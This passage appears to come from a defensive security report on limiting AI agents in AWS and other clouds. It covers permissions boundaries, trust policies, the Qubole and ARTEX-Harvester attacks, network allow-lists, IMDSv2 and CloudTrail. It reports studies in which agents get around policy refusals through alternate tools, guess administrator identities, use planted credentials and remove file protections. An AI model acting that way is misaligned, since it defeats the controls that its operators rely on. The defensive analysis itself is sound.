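AWS recommends keeping resources out of the management account, using it only for tasks that require it, and regularly reviewing who has access. These measures work well against agents because they leave only a handful of roles to check in that account, whereas a company with thousands of roles in its member accounts may never find every chain between them. The company should also make sure that none of its own agents, and no automated pipeline that an agent can edit, has a credential for the management account.

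### Permissions boundaries as a ceiling for one role

A permissions boundary limits a single user or role in the way an SCP limits an account. AWS recommends one on every role that an agent runs under, because the boundary still limits the agent if somebody widens the role's policies. This makes it a good defence when people habitually add permissions each time an agent reports an access error.

Unlike an SCP, a permissions boundary sits inside the account, where an administrator can remove it. According to AWS's *DeleteRolePermissionsBoundary*, removing it might widen the role's permissions. The role must therefore be unable to remove its own boundary, replace it with a weaker one or edit the policy that defines it.

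In an AWS example, an administrator named María lets her colleague Zhang create users only if he attaches a permissions boundary to them. When Zhang forgets the boundary, AWS rejects the request, and he can create the user only after adding it. The control doesn't depend on Zhang's attention or good intentions, so it would work equally well with an agent in his place.

In the example, Zhang can't read files in S3, but he can create a user who can and then sign in as that user. María is therefore effectively trusting him with those files, as AWS acknowledges. Zhang's own boundary limits P(Zhang), what he can do directly, but through the users he creates he can do anything the boundary for new identities permits. That boundary therefore has to be narrow enough that it would be safe for Zhang to have every permission it allows.

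Zhang can also reset passwords and create keys for existing users. María excludes her own user so he can't take it over. Any other administrator without a boundary would need the same protection.

A boundary can thus stop an agent from becoming an administrator through the role it limits, but an agent that becomes one by another path can remove the boundary. An SCP can forbid that removal, as the AWS rule for protected roles does. Used together, the boundary can be tailored to one job while the SCP keeps it in place.

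### Google Cloud and Azure

Google Cloud splits the functions of an SCP among several controls. One of these, the deny policy, blocks listed principals from using listed permissions and can name exceptions. It can apply to an organisation, a folder of projects or a single project, and a project owner can't override a deny set at a higher level. Deny policies support only some permissions, so a company has to check that they cover the action it wants to forbid.

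Organisation policies in Google Cloud restrict how people may configure resources. For example, a company can forbid long-lived keys for service accounts, whatever permissions the caller has. This removes a type of credential that an agent might find, which is often more useful than restricting what the agent can do with it. Google Cloud has no equivalent of a management account that is automatically exempt from these policies, but an intruder who can administer them can still change them.

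Azure offers customers less direct control. A deny assignment blocks actions even if a role grants them, but customers can't create one directly. Azure creates them for particular purposes, such as protecting resources that a deployment manages. Azure Policy, which customers control, can block the creation or modification of a resource that breaks a rule, and the deletion of chosen resources. Its rules are mostly based on the resource's properties, whereas an SCP can deny almost any action to everyone in an account.

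An Azure management group contains several subscriptions, and someone who administers only one of them can't change a policy set on the group. The closest equivalent to AWS's management account is the Global Administrator of the company's directory, who can take control of access to every subscription. On all three platforms, then, the rules set above an account are secure only if the few identities that can edit them are secure.

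### What agents do after a refusal

There appears to be no public test or incident report in which an agent tried an action covered by an SCP. Sonrai showed that SCPs block such requests, but a person chose and sent them. It is reasonable to be confident that AWS will block an action listed in an SCP deny rule, because a single request can check this. There is much less reason to be confident that a determined agent will fail to get the same result another way, because nobody has published how often agents succeed.

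The closest experiment uses simulated tools instead of cloud permissions. In *From Denial to Detour*, Lian, Tsai and colleagues (2026) gave nine inexpensive models ordinary office tasks and refused the first tool call as a policy violation. A second tool could produce the same forbidden result, and the models used it in 3 to 30% of runs, even though they were told clearly that policy was the reason for the refusal. When the refusal also included a sentence suggesting another tool, seven of the nine models reached the forbidden result in 46 to 100% of runs.

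No model reached the result when there was no second tool. The simulation guaranteed this, so it isn't evidence of the models' restraint. It does show that an SCP's deny rules have to cover every route to a result, so that the protection doesn't depend on how the agent reacts.

Lian and colleagues also ran agents on real files. A rule forbade moving a customer list into a folder that an outside vendor could read, but didn't forbid copying it there. One model, which wasn't looking for a gap, copied the file directly in 15 of 20 runs and never encountered the rule. An organisation's own agent can therefore get past an incomplete SCP by choosing an action that the policy's author didn't think of.

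The wording of a refusal also matters. One model switched to the second tool in 15% of runs after a stated denial, but in 74% after an unexplained failure. AWS's error message gives the SCP as the reason for a refusal, which may help a well-meaning agent to stop but won't deter one whose operator wants it to continue.

Some agents respond to a refusal by trying another identity. In *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026) gave small models database accounts with limited permissions. In one task that the account wasn't allowed to complete, the agents guessed at administrator identities in 127 of 288 trials, or 44%. The databases refused every guess. Elsewhere in the study, agents used a planted administrator credential in 24 of 4,032 trials, mostly after a refusal. In an AWS member account, an SCP's ban would still apply to an agent with a genuine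 administrator credential, unless the credential belonged to an exempted role.

Agents also try to change the control itself. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) describes models that treated a locked file as an obstacle to their task and changed its permissions or removed its protection. An agent could also remove a permissions boundary if its role allowed it. To change or remove an SCP, it would need access to the management account or to an account with delegated control over the organisation's policies.

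## When do trust policies let an outsider in?

A trust policy lets an outsider take on a role if the request comes from an identity the policy accepts and meets its conditions, no matter who is using that identity. In October 2026, an intruder used a vendor's stolen credentials to take on roles at more than a dozen companies, whose policies allowed the requests. Soon afterwards, attacking agents used their access to one company's code to get into its cloud environment, because the trust policy for its build system allowed requests from branches the agents had just created.

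### What the role's owner takes on faith

Companies commonly open roles to another account in the same organisation, to an outside vendor's account, or to a build system, which tests and deploys code automatically.

| Trusted party | What the trust policy checks | What the role's owner takes on faith |
|---|---|---|
| Another account in the organisation | The caller's account or identity | That the other account is secure and its administrators choose carefully who may use the role |
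| A vendor's account | The caller's account or identity, and usually an external ID | That the vendor's credentials are still in its own hands and it acts for the right customer |
| A build system | Who issued a signed token, for whom, and for which code | That only the right people can start a job that receives such a token |

If a role's trust policy names a whole AWS account, that account's administrators decide which of its identities can take on the role. For example, if a role in a company's production account trusts the company's test account, an agent that becomes an administrator in the test account can give any identity there permission to take on the production role. The agent can then reach any data that role can, through an account that companies often guard less carefully than production.

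Accounts created within an AWS organisation normally come with an administrator role that trusts the management account. The role has the same default name everywhere, and the intruder in the Sysdig case tried to assume the role but failed. An intruder who already controls the management account would normally succeed.

### The confused deputy

A vendor that serves many customers from one account can end up using one customer's role on behalf of another. AWS's *The confused deputy problem* explains this with an invented vendor, Example Corp, which monitors cloud spending. A company creates a role that trusts Example Corp's account and gives the vendor the role's identifier. Role identifiers aren't secret, so another customer can learn or guess this one and give it to Example Corp as its own. Example Corp then uses the first company's role to work in that company's account for the second customer.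 AWS allows this because the request comes from the account that the role trusts.

Example Corp is a "confused deputy", a party with legitimate power that someone else tricks into misusing it. The usual remedy is an external ID, a value that the vendor assigns to each customer and includes in the requests it makes for that customer. The first company's ID is 12345, and its trust policy requires that value. The second company's ID is 67890, so when it asks Example Corp to use the first company's role, Example Corp sends 67890 and AWS refuses the request.

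The second customer can't get around this by asking repeatedly, or even by learning the first company's ID, because it doesn't control which ID Example Corp sends. An agent posing as a customer would face the same obstacle. The vendor has to assign the IDs itself, because if customers could choose their own, the second customer could choose 12345.

The protection also fails if a customer leaves the condition out. AWS advises vendors to test each new role with and without the correct ID, and not to store a role that works without it.

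AWS's own services can be confused deputies too. If a storage bucket accepts logs from CloudTrail without conditions, a stranger who knows the bucket's name can have CloudTrail write logs from their own account into it. AWS services include the account and organisation they are acting for in their requests, so a bucket policy or an RCP can prevent this by checking those details.

### When the vendor itself is compromised

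An external ID helps an honest vendor avoid a mistake, but it doesn't prove that the vendor sent the request. AWS doesn't treat the ID as a secret. Anyone with permission to view the role can read it, and a vendor may use something as simple as a customer number. The vendor also needs every customer's ID for its daily work, so an intruder in its systems may find the IDs along with the credentials.

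A vendor's identity can do everything allowed by any of the roles that its customers have created for it. External IDs limit what one customer can reach through the vendor, but they don't limit an intruder who controls the vendor's identity and has the IDs.

External IDs may still help if a thief has the vendor's credentials but not its list of IDs. A long random ID is practically impossible to guess, even for a persistent agent. But a six-digit customer number has only a million possible values, and an agent that could make 100 guesses a second would try them all in under three hours.

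### The abuse of Qubole's account

Qubole is a data-processing platform that works inside its customers' AWS accounts, using roles they create for it. Between 14 and 26 October 2026, an intruder used credentials from Qubole's AWS account to take on these roles. *Trusted by Default* (Morrow, Johnstone and Read, 2026) describes the investigation by the security company Wiz. Every role request that the paper attributes to the intruder included an external ID and succeeded. The intruder then downloaded files and collected passwords and keys, reading whatever each role could access.

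Sentra, the data security company that discovered the attack, reports in *Inside the Qubole Supply Chain Attack* (2026) that every Qubole role required an external ID and that the intruder gave the right one each time. That rules out guessing, so the intruder presumably had a list of the roles and their IDs. The published accounts don't explain how the intruder got the IDs or Qubole's credentials. AWS said its services operated as designed, according to Capstone Technologies Group's *TruffleHog-Linked Hackers Exploit Trusted AWS Access to Breach Cloud Environments*.

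Sentra puts the number of victims at "more than a dozen organizations" in one passage and at dozens of Qubole customers in another. Arghire (2026), in *Over a Dozen Organizations Hit in Qubole Supply Chain Attack*, uses the lower figure. The intruder first tested the credentials on one low-value role. Later, the intruder assumed all the roles that trusted Qubole in a matter of minutes, at about a second per role. At one point the intruder read about 100 passwords and keys in seven minutes.

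None of these sources attributes the attack to an AI agent, and Wiz does not attribute it to any particular group, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Qubole : des accès cloud oubliés exposent les entreprises au vol de données* (2026). The attack's speed doesn't show whether an agent was involved, because an ordinary script can request a role every second. The case is therefore evidence about trust policies but not about agents.

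Sentra argues that the victims weren't careless, since they had set up their roles as AWS recommends. That is fair regarding the external IDs, but many customers had stopped using Qubole without removing its access. In most of the environments that Wiz examined, the intruder made the only role requests from Qubole's account that month. Before the attack, Sentra had flagged one Qubole role that nobody had used for months but that could still reach sensitive data.

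The trust policy worked as designed for companies that still used Qubole, but it did not protect them against theft from the vendor. Former customers could have prevented the access by deleting a role they no longer needed.

### Would a key have been safer?

Giving a vendor a role is better than giving it a long-lived key. With a role, the two companies don't have to share a secret, as the security company Praetorian points out. If an intruder steals the vendor's credentials, the vendor can disable them and stop new sessions with all its customers at once. With long-lived keys, every customer would have to replace its own key after an intruder stole them from the vendor.

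Vendors that stored customers' keys also had security incidents that October. *“Black October” for AI Developer Platforms* (Read and McCarthy, 2026) lists nine companies that disclosed incidents that month, three of which reported signs of an attack by a swarm of agents. Wiz traced two stolen customer keys to one of the affected vendors. Someone tested both within 30 minutes of the theft, in a one-minute sweep of keys from several organisations. If agents can break into vendors, they can presumably also steal credentials like those used in the Qubole attack.

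Some Qubole customers had used AWS keys instead of roles. Between 8 and 11 October, an intruder also compromised a few environments using customers' own keys for Qubole. Wiz found no definite link between the two campaigns.

### Tokens from a build system

A build system also needs cloud access to deploy the code it has tested. A system such as GitHub Actions can use the OpenID Connect (OIDC) standard to give each job a signed token instead of storing a cloud key. The cloud provider checks the token and issues temporary credentials. According to GitHub's *OpenID Connect reference*, the token contains the issuer, the audience (the intended recipient) and the subject, which can identify the job's repository and branch. A repository is a project's collection of code, and a branch is a separate line of changes within it.

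The signature proves that GitHub issued the token, but GitHub issues tokens for any user's jobs, so a trust policy also has to check the subject. In 2023, several groups of researchers found companies that hadn't included this check, according to Wiz's *Avoiding mistakes with AWS OIDC integration conditions*. Any GitHub user could have assumed those companies' roles.

AWS has since made this mistake much harder to repeat. AWS's *Identity-provider controls for shared OIDC providers* explains that AWS refuses to create or update a role that trusts GitHub Actions unless the trust policy checks the subject. The Japanese cloud consultancy Classmethod tried to leave the check out and got an error. But the condition can be a pattern that matches many subjects, so passing AWS's check doesn't mean that the trust is narrow. How narrow it is depends on what the pattern covers:

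| Subject the policy accepts | Who can take on the role |
|---|---|
| Any | Any GitHub user |
| Any repository in the company's GitHub organisation | Anyone who can change code in any of those repositories |
| One repository, any branch | Anyone who can create or change a branch there |
| One repository, one branch | Anyone who can change that branch |

People with access to the code can reach the cloud without holding a cloud credential. BoostSecurity's *Weak GitHub OIDC Claim Verification* warns that when a role is open to every repository in an organisation, any member who can change one of those repositories can run a job that takes on the role. It recommends giving such a role minimal permissions and restricting more powerful roles to jobs that run on a protected branch or tag (a label for a version of the code).

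### The ARTEX-Harvester campaign

Attackers exploited an overly broad trust of this kind in autumn 2026. McCarthy and Ramati (2026), in *Agentic Attacks in the Wild*, describe a campaign that Wiz calls ARTEX-Harvester. It is one of a dozen campaigns by attacking agents that Wiz is tracking. Wiz linked it, with varying confidence, to activity at more than a dozen organisations between late October and mid-November.

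The evidence that agents were involved is much stronger here than in the Qubole case. The attackers' tools labelled their work as penetration testing and numbered their tasks, and the numbers helped Wiz link victims. The operator tried many ways in at once, including stolen credentials, publicly readable storage, sign-up and password-reset pages, and sign-in systems. Almost every request came from a different address.

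In one success that McCarthy and Ramati describe in detail, the operator used stolen credentials to enter a company's private code repositories and create new branches. Jobs on those branches could obtain cloud access through the trust granted to the build system. The operator used the jobs to collect secrets available to the build system and records of how the company had set up its cloud infrastructure.

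The trust policy was missing a restriction on the branch. If it had accepted only a named branch the company used for deployment, jobs on new branches would not have received cloud credentials.

When a trust policy accepts only a trusted branch, that branch also needs protection in the code repository. Otherwise an intruder who can't use a new branch can change the trusted one. That protection fails if the intruder can remove it, as TeamPCP did.

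Closing this path might not have stopped the operator altogether, because the operator was also using a token stolen from an application to take over a cluster, a group of machines that run software together. That second path relied on excessive permissions within the cluster and didn't involve the build system's trust.

### Narrowing the trust

For a build system, the narrowest practical trust policy usually allows access from only one protected branch of one repository. The subject can include the repository and branch, and GitHub documents how to restrict access to a particular branch or tag.

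When a trust policy admits another AWS account, the owner can name a single role in it instead of the whole account. An intruder then needs that role, and a credential for another identity in the account isn't enough unless it can be used to get the role. The Qubole case suggests that this would help only partly. The intruder started with a user that Wiz saw only in the attack, so a trust policy that named the identity Qubole normally used would have refused it. Four days later, the intruder began using a second user that also carried Qubole's legitimate traffic, and a policy that named this user would have let the intruder in.

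Shorter sessions help mainly after someone has discovered the theft. As long as a vendor's stolen credentials work, an intruder can keep opening new sessions. Replacing the credentials doesn't end sessions that AWS has already issued, as Le Monde Informatique notes. If a session can last 12 hours, an intruder who opens one just before the replacement may keep access for nearly that long. Even the shortest session AWS allows for a role, 15 minutes, is twice as long as Qubole's intruder needed to read about 100 secrets.

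RCPs apply above the account level and cover the AWS service that issues temporary credentials, so a company can use one to deny role requests from all outside AWS accounts except those of approved vendors. Removing a former vendor from the approved list blocks its new requests to every role in the company's member accounts, including roles that still trust it. Such an RCP wouldn't have protected current Qubole customers, because they would have had to approve Qubole, but it could have protected former customers who had removed Qubole from their list.

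What a vendor can do once it has assumed the role depends on the role's permissions, not on any of these measures. According to Sentra, the Qubole roles could read nearly all the data that the intruder went after. A role that could read only the files Qubole processed would have exposed much less.

### Why forgotten trusts suit a thorough searcher

A person with stolen vendor credentials might start with the biggest customers or the roles in daily use. An attacker that tries every role doesn't need to know which are promising, and at Qubole's rate of about one second per role, it could try 1,000 in roughly 17 minutes. Most of the roles that Qubole's intruder assumed were otherwise unused, so an attacker who tried only active roles would have missed most of them.

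Each forgotten vendor also adds risk with no benefit to the company. For example, a company might have given 30 vendors access but still use only 12. If each vendor independently has a 2% chance of losing its credentials in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98³⁰, or about 45%. Revoking the 18 unused vendors' access lowers it to 1 − 0.98¹², or about 22%, without disrupting anyone's work.

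A company may also leave a trust policy for a build system in place after it is no longer needed. If the company gives up its repository or organisation name on GitHub, somebody else may be able to register it, and a policy that checks only the name could then accept the new owner's jobs. GitHub (2026) announced in April that the default subject for new repositories would include permanent identifiers as well as names, so that a new owner of an old name would no longer match. Older repositories don't get this default automatically, and they are the most likely to have forgotten trust policies.

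Companies can search for forgotten trusts as thoroughly as an attacker can. IAM Access Analyzer can list the roles that outsiders can assume and the roles that nobody has used recently. A role on both lists is a good candidate for removal. But the first list leaves out access from accounts in the company's chosen zone of trust, so it can miss an old trust between a test account and a production account.

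## Do network conditions stop stolen credentials?

A network condition can make a stolen credential useless outside the networks its owner has approved, no matter how many addresses the thief tries. It doesn't stop an agent that sends its requests from inside one of those networks. People often confuse this control, known as allow-listing, with two others:

| Control | What it does | Main weakness |
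|---|---|---|
| Address blocking | Refuses requests from addresses known to be bad | An attacker can switch to a new address |
| Allow-listing | Refuses requests from everywhere except approved networks | An attacker can work from inside an approved network |
| Metadata service protection | Makes it harder to take credentials from a rented machine | Software on the machine can still get them |

### Blocking known bad addresses

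Address blocking works only if an attacker reuses an address. The intruder in the Sysdig case had a tool that changed the address for every request. According to Brucato and Clark, this also defeats security tools that group suspicious activity by address. McCarthy and Ramati counted more than 220 addresses in the ARTEX-Harvester campaign's attack on one target. They conclude that blocking addresses, or sharing lists of them, does very little against such campaigns.

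If a defender blocks every address right after its first suspicious request, an attacker who sends 1,000 requests from one address loses 999 of them. The attacker loses 780 with 220 addresses and none with a new address for each request.

Blocking whole address ranges would catch more requests, but ARTEX-Harvester's traffic came through home connections and ordinary internet providers, which real customers also use. Overlaps in the pool of relay addresses still helped Wiz link the victims.

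### Allowing only known good networks

With an allow-list, AWS refuses requests from any address that isn't on the list, so having 220 outside addresses doesn't help an intruder. Such a condition could have made the key in the Sysdig case useless from the intruder's own computers, although Brucato and Clark don't mention one.

AWS's *Establishing a data perimeter on AWS* describes the expected networks as mainly a company's office addresses and its virtual private clouds (VPCs), the private networks it runs inside AWS. One of its examples is a developer who moves to a coffee shop while their credentials are still valid. The condition blocks the developer's requests from there, as it would a thief's.

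A company can easily list its office IP addresses, but for machines in a VPC it normally needs private endpoints, which connect the VPC to particular AWS services. When a request comes through an endpoint, AWS can identify the VPC and organisation the endpoint belongs to, so a policy can accept all of the organisation's endpoints without listing them.

Some legitimate requests come from AWS's own networks. When a user uploads an encrypted file to S3, for example, S3 asks the key service for an encryption key using the user's credentials. CloudTrail delivers logs to a bucket under an identity of its own. AWS's example policy for S3 therefore refuses a request only if it comes from none of four origins:

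- C = the company's office addresses
- E = the organisation's private endpoints
- D = AWS services using their own identities
- F = AWS services using the caller's credentials

The allowed set is C ∪ E ∪ D ∪ F, so each further exception makes it larger. Companies often need more exceptions for business partners or roles that AWS services use to copy files between buckets.

AWS suggests exempting such roles by giving them a tag, a label that policies can check. Anyone who can change tags could then exempt a role, so the company has to protect the tags with an SCP. It also needs a rule that keeps out identities from other organisations, because an outsider could put the same tag on their own role.

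A company can apply the condition to its resources through an RCP or to its identities through an SCP. The SCP is harder to get right. For example, AWS Glue, a data-processing service, can run a job inside the customer's VPC, but it uses the job's role from Glue's own network to set up the network connections, so a strict SCP on that role would stop the job.

AWS therefore recommends applying the SCP only to the identities whose credentials thieves are most likely to obtain and misuse. Only the RCP, which covers fewer services, would restrict a thief with any other identity's credential. Coverage also depends on which actions a policy lists, so a condition on S3 alone protects stored files but not databases or AI models.

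### Tying a credential to one machine

A company-wide allow-list lets a credential work from any of the company's networks. If a company has 400 machines, each with its own role, an intruder on any one of them could use credentials stolen from the other 399.

AWS's *How to use policies to restrict where EC2 instance credentials can be* describes a narrower rule for machines rented from EC2, AWS's computing service. EC2 issues each machine temporary credentials that carry the machine's VPC and private address. A policy can compare these with the VPC and address a request came from, and refuse the request if they differ. A credential copied to another machine then won't work there, even if the company runs both machines.

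The rule refuses every request that doesn't pass through a private endpoint, so a company has to make exceptions for services it reaches in other ways. AWS's example exempts IAM, which would be risky for a role that can change users or policies, because a thief could use those permissions from anywhere.

The rule also doesn't cover credentials that EC2 didn't issue, such as an IAM user's access key, which isn't tied to any machine. According to Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2026), 30% of IAM users with active keys have one more than three years old. An ordinary allow-list is the better network control for IAM user keys.

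### What a data perimeter promises

AWS treats network conditions as one part of a data perimeter, a set of organisation-wide rules about who can reach what, and from where. AWS's *Building a Data Perimeter on AWS* (2025) expresses its goal as a logical condition:

access ⇒ trusted identity ∧ trusted resource ∧ expected network

In other words, AWS should refuse a request if any of the three is missing. AWS's *Establish permissions guardrails using data perimeters* divides this into six objectives:

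| Perimeter | First objective | Second objective |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Only trusted identities can reach the company's resources (RCP) | Only trusted identities can use the company's networks (endpoint policy) |
| Resource | The company's identities can reach only trusted resources (SCP) | Machines on the company's networks can reach only trusted resources (endpoint policy) |
| Network | The company's identities work only from expected networks (SCP) | The company's resources accept requests only from expected networks (RCP) |

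An endpoint policy is attached to a private endpoint and limits which requests can pass through it.

AWS calls the three conditions "necessary (but not sufficient)". The perimeter doesn't replace least privilege, because a request from a trusted role on an expected network to a trusted bucket passes even if the role has no good reason to read that bucket. The perimeter also inherits the exemptions of SCPs and RCPs, such as the one for service-linked roles. Some of the newer endpoint conditions can give unintended results with services that don't support them, so AWS advises using them only when every service in the policy supports them.

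Few companies have built perimeters at the level of the whole organisation. Datadog found some form of data perimeter in 55% of the organisations it studied in 2026, up from 40% a year earlier. Most had written the rules into individual bucket policies. Only 2.3% used SCPs for this purpose and 0.4% used RCPs.

These figures overstate the use of network conditions, because Datadog also counted policies that check only which account or organisation a caller or resource belongs to. Datadog included any organisation that had at least one such policy.

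Datadog also found that 14% of organisations run EC2 machines in their management account, up from 9%. A perimeter built on SCPs and RCPs does not cover those machines.

### Protecting the metadata service

Network conditions limit where a thief can use a credential. Version 2 of the AWS metadata service is meant to prevent one common way of stealing it. In version 1, software on a machine can get the temporary credentials of the machine's role with a single ordinary request. An attacker therefore needs only a server-side request forgery flaw in a web application, like the one Zealot used, to steal them.

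Cloud-audit's *EC2 IMDSv1 enabled* reports that the 2019 Capital One breach began this way, through a misconfigured web application firewall. AWS released IMDSv2 later that year.

AWS's *Add defense in depth against open firewalls, reverse proxies, and SSRF vulnerabilities* explains that version 2 of the metadata service requires software to get a secret token first and include it in every request for credentials. Software gets the token by sending a PUT request, a type that websites rarely need. An outsider who can only choose which link the application fetches can't make it send a PUT request, and so can't get a token. Perplexity's own application stopped a similar theft, whereas with version 2 the metadata service itself rejects the request.

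AWS considered a simpler protection that requires a fixed header (an extra line of information) in every request, but it found many flaws that let attackers add any header they liked. AWS analyzed real flaws and found that version 2 blocks the "vast majority" of them. The exceptions would be flaws that give an outsider nearly full control over the requests an application sends.

Version 2 also does not issue a token if the request contains a header normally added by proxies, which relay requests for others. By default, the reply containing the token can travel only one network step, so it can't leave the machine. AWS's *IMDSv2* explains that Amazon Linux 2023, AWS's own operating system, allows two steps so that programs in containers (isolated environments on the same machine) can use the service. The extra step also lets a compromised container request the machine's credentials.

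AWS's *Incident response guide for AWS CloudTrail investigations* describes a September 2025 case in which an intruder used a flaw in a web application to take a role's credentials from version 1. AWS refused the intruder's attempt to create a new user, but about 90 minutes later the intruder was running an AI model through Bedrock, which the role could use even though the web application didn't need it. AWS concludes that version 2 alone would have stopped the attack at its first step.

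A network condition could have stopped the same attack at its second step. The requests came from a Windows computer at an outside address, where there was no reason to use a web server's role. The address never changed, so even blocking it would have helped. But AWS doesn't attribute the attack to an agent, and the agents in ARTEX-Harvester were much harder to stop this way.

Datadog Security Labs' *From detection to enforcement* reports that the share of EC2 machines enforcing version 2 rose from 21% in 2023 to 32% in 2024. By October 2025 it had reached about half, with older machines lagging behind, according to *Key learnings from the 2025 State of Cloud Security study* (Tafani-Dereeper, 2025). A machine that offers both versions is no safer than one that offers only version 1, because an attacker can choose version 1.

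AWS's *Transition to using Instance Metadata Service Version 2* describes an account-wide setting that enforces version 2, but it doesn't affect existing machines that still have version 1 turned on. The customer has to change those separately. In the meantime, the customer can use a policy to refuse credentials that came from version 1, since AWS marks every EC2 credential with the version that delivered it. An agent could still steal such a credential but couldn't use it where that policy applied.

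### Software already on the machine

Version 2 doesn't protect credentials from software running on the machine itself. Such software can request a token and then the credentials, just as a legitimate program does. AWS's *Use instance metadata to manage your EC2 instance* warns that anyone with direct access to a machine, and potentially any software running on it, can view its metadata. Although the token works only on the machine that requested it, the credentials obtained with it can be used elsewhere unless a network condition prevents it.

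Malware can reach a company's systems even if the company's own code has no flaws. Datadog describes Shai-Hulud, a malware family that spreads through software packages and looks for several kinds of cloud credentials, including those in the metadata service. Datadog found that 60% of organisations run package versions released less than 24 hours earlier. The community usually catches a hijacked package within a few hours, so waiting briefly before installing new versions would avoid many of these infections.

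An agent that breaks into a server is in the same position as the malware. GPT-6.2 Astra's results suggest that well-defended servers are at risk too.

### When the agent is inside the network

Zealot started inside the Google Cloud environment it attacked and then moved to a connected network, so an allow-list that covered both networks would have accepted its requests. Unit 42 doesn't report any network conditions in the environment, so the test can't show how well they work. It does show that an agent can carry out a whole attack from inside networks that such an allow-list would accept.

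Zealot also got past the metadata service on Google Cloud, which has better default protection than AWS has historically had. An earlier edition of Datadog's study reports that Google Cloud and Azure enforce protections similar to version 2 by default. A suitable web flaw can evidently get round Google's protection, though Unit 42 doesn't explain how this one did.

A rule like AWS's, which ties a credential to one machine, could have made the attack harder if Zealot used the stolen credential on its own machine. But Zealot also planted a login key, which could have let it work from the machine the rule allows.

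An agent that starts outside the victim's network can also get inside it. In the ARTEX-Harvester attack that McCarthy and Ramati describe in detail, the operator soon ran a program inside the victim's cluster to collect credentials from one of its machines. Any requests sent to AWS from there would have come from the victim's network, so the hundreds of relay addresses would no longer have mattered.

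Allow-listing still helps considerably because an attacker needs access to an approved network as well as a credential. With the condition in place, a key left in a public bucket is not enough on its own. Allow-listing helps most when the approved networks are small and the machines in them are well protected. It helps least against the company's own agents, which normally run inside an approved network, although it can still limit the use of credentials that someone takes from them.

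### Restricting what can leave

Outbound restrictions limit where machines and identities can send data, which can make theft harder even after an agent has read the files. Tafani-Dereeper gives the example of a rule that lets certain machines write only to storage buckets in their own account, whatever permissions their roles have.

An ordinary firewall can block connections to unknown websites, but it has trouble with traffic to the cloud provider. A company's bucket and a thief's bucket can both be in S3, and a firewall that sees only a connection to S3 can't easily distinguish between them. Blocking all traffic to S3 would break much of the company's own software.

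AWS addresses this with the resource perimeter, which it says lets a company's identities reach only trusted resources and applies the same limit to every request sent from the company's network, regardless of who makes it. Both rules are necessary because the first is an SCP, which doesn't apply if an agent on a company machine uses a credential from the attacker's own AWS account. The second rule, an endpoint policy, has to block that request.

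Endpoint policies are easy to get wrong. AWS warns against a condition that checks only whether the caller and the bucket belong to the same organisation. An outsider who uses their own credential to reach their own bucket passes that check, because both belong to the outsider's organisation. The policy has to name the company's organisation.

Outbound rules also apply only when data leaves the trusted resources. If a rule trusts every bucket in the company's environment, it allows an export to a new bucket there, like Zealot's, and can stop the data only when it later leaves that environment. Companies also need exceptions for storage owned by AWS or business partners, and an agent could send data to any of that storage if the agent can write to it and the attacker can read it.

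## Does audit logging survive, and does it help in time?

A CloudTrail log can survive an intruder who becomes an administrator if the company keeps a copy outside the intruder's reach. The log is much less certain to help in time, because AWS takes about five minutes on average to deliver a record, and in one set of tests more than half of the attacking agents had reached a goal within five minutes.

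### What CloudTrail records

According to AWS, CloudTrail records API calls from any client, so an agent can't avoid the log by switching tools. Whether a call is logged depends more on its type. To keep a long-term log, a company sets up a trail, which delivers records to a storage bucket. By default, a trail includes only management events, which AWS's *Logging management events* describes as operations on the account's resources, such as changing a role's policy. It leaves out data events, which are operations on what those resources contain, such as reading a stored file. Customers have to turn these on and pay extra for them, according to AWS's *Logging data events*.

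| Activity | In the log by default? |
|---|---|
| Creating a user or changing a role's permissions | Yes |
| Taking on a role | Yes |
| Reading, writing or deleting a file in S3 | No |
| Running a Lambda function | No |
| Using an AI model through Bedrock | Depends on the endpoint |
| The text of prompts and answers in Bedrock | No, this needs a separate log |

With default logging settings, a company can usually reconstruct how an intruder gained permissions but not which files the intruder read. AWS's *WKLD.07* therefore advises customers to log data events for any bucket with sensitive or business-critical data.

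In a case from AWS's incident response team, an intruder listed the files in a bucket, and CloudTrail then showed nothing from that session for almost 14 minutes, until the intruder deleted three files within 13 seconds. But S3's separate access log shows that the intruder had copied two of the files about three minutes after the first call, a theft that an investigator relying on CloudTrail alone would have missed.

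How CloudTrail classifies a request to an AI model depends on the endpoint that receives it. AWS's *Monitor bedrock-mantle API calls using CloudTrail* lists model requests as management events on bedrock-runtime and as data events on bedrock-mantle. Calls to agents hosted in Bedrock are always data events, according to AWS's *Monitor Amazon Bedrock API calls using CloudTrail*. Neither kind of event replaces the model invocation log, which keeps the full request and response and is described in AWS's *Monitor model invocation using CloudWatch Logs and Amazon S3*. The company in the Sysdig case had left invocation logging off.

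CloudTrail also records only calls to AWS. If an agent breaks into a rented web server and searches its files, CloudTrail records nothing until the agent uses a credential it found there to call AWS. Researchers have reported other gaps in cloud providers' logging, and providers have fixed some.

### Keeping a copy that an administrator can't change

An intruder who gains administrator rights in an account can normally delete any log stored there. The first protection is to deliver the log to a bucket in a separate account, where those rights don't apply and few people have access.

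The second protection is write-once storage, which S3 calls Object Lock. In its strict mode, nobody, including the root user of the account that holds the files, can change or delete a file before a set date. Until then, the only way to lose the files is to close the account, and AWS allows 90 days to reopen it. This protection matters if an intruder controls the management account, which can usually get into the log account.

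Integrity checks can show whether anyone has tampered with the log. Every hour, CloudTrail can produce a digest file that contains a hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents, for each log file from that hour. The digest also contains the hash of the previous digest:

Dₙ = [H(L₁), …, H(Lₖ), H(Dₙ₋₁)]

Here L₁ to Lₖ are the hour's log files, H is the hash function and Dₙ is the new digest. AWS signs every digest with a private key that customers never hold. If an intruder edits a log file, the file's hash no longer matches the digest. The intruder can't forge a matching digest without AWS's signature, and deleting the digest leaves a break in the chain. These checks help only if someone runs them, and they can't restore a missing file.

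All three measures protect records that AWS has already delivered. To keep receiving new records, the company also has to stop an account administrator from switching the trail off, which an SCP can do. Even without a trail, AWS keeps 90 days of management events that customers can view but not delete.

None of these protections depends on the intruder's skill or persistence, so the audit log is one of the easier things to defend against an agent, provided the company turned on logging for the right events beforehand.

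### The time available

For a log to prevent harm, three delays together have to be shorter than the attack:

D + T + C < A

D is the time AWS takes to deliver the record, T is the time to triage it (notice it and decide it is serious), and C is the time to contain the intruder. A is the time from the first suspicious call to the harm.

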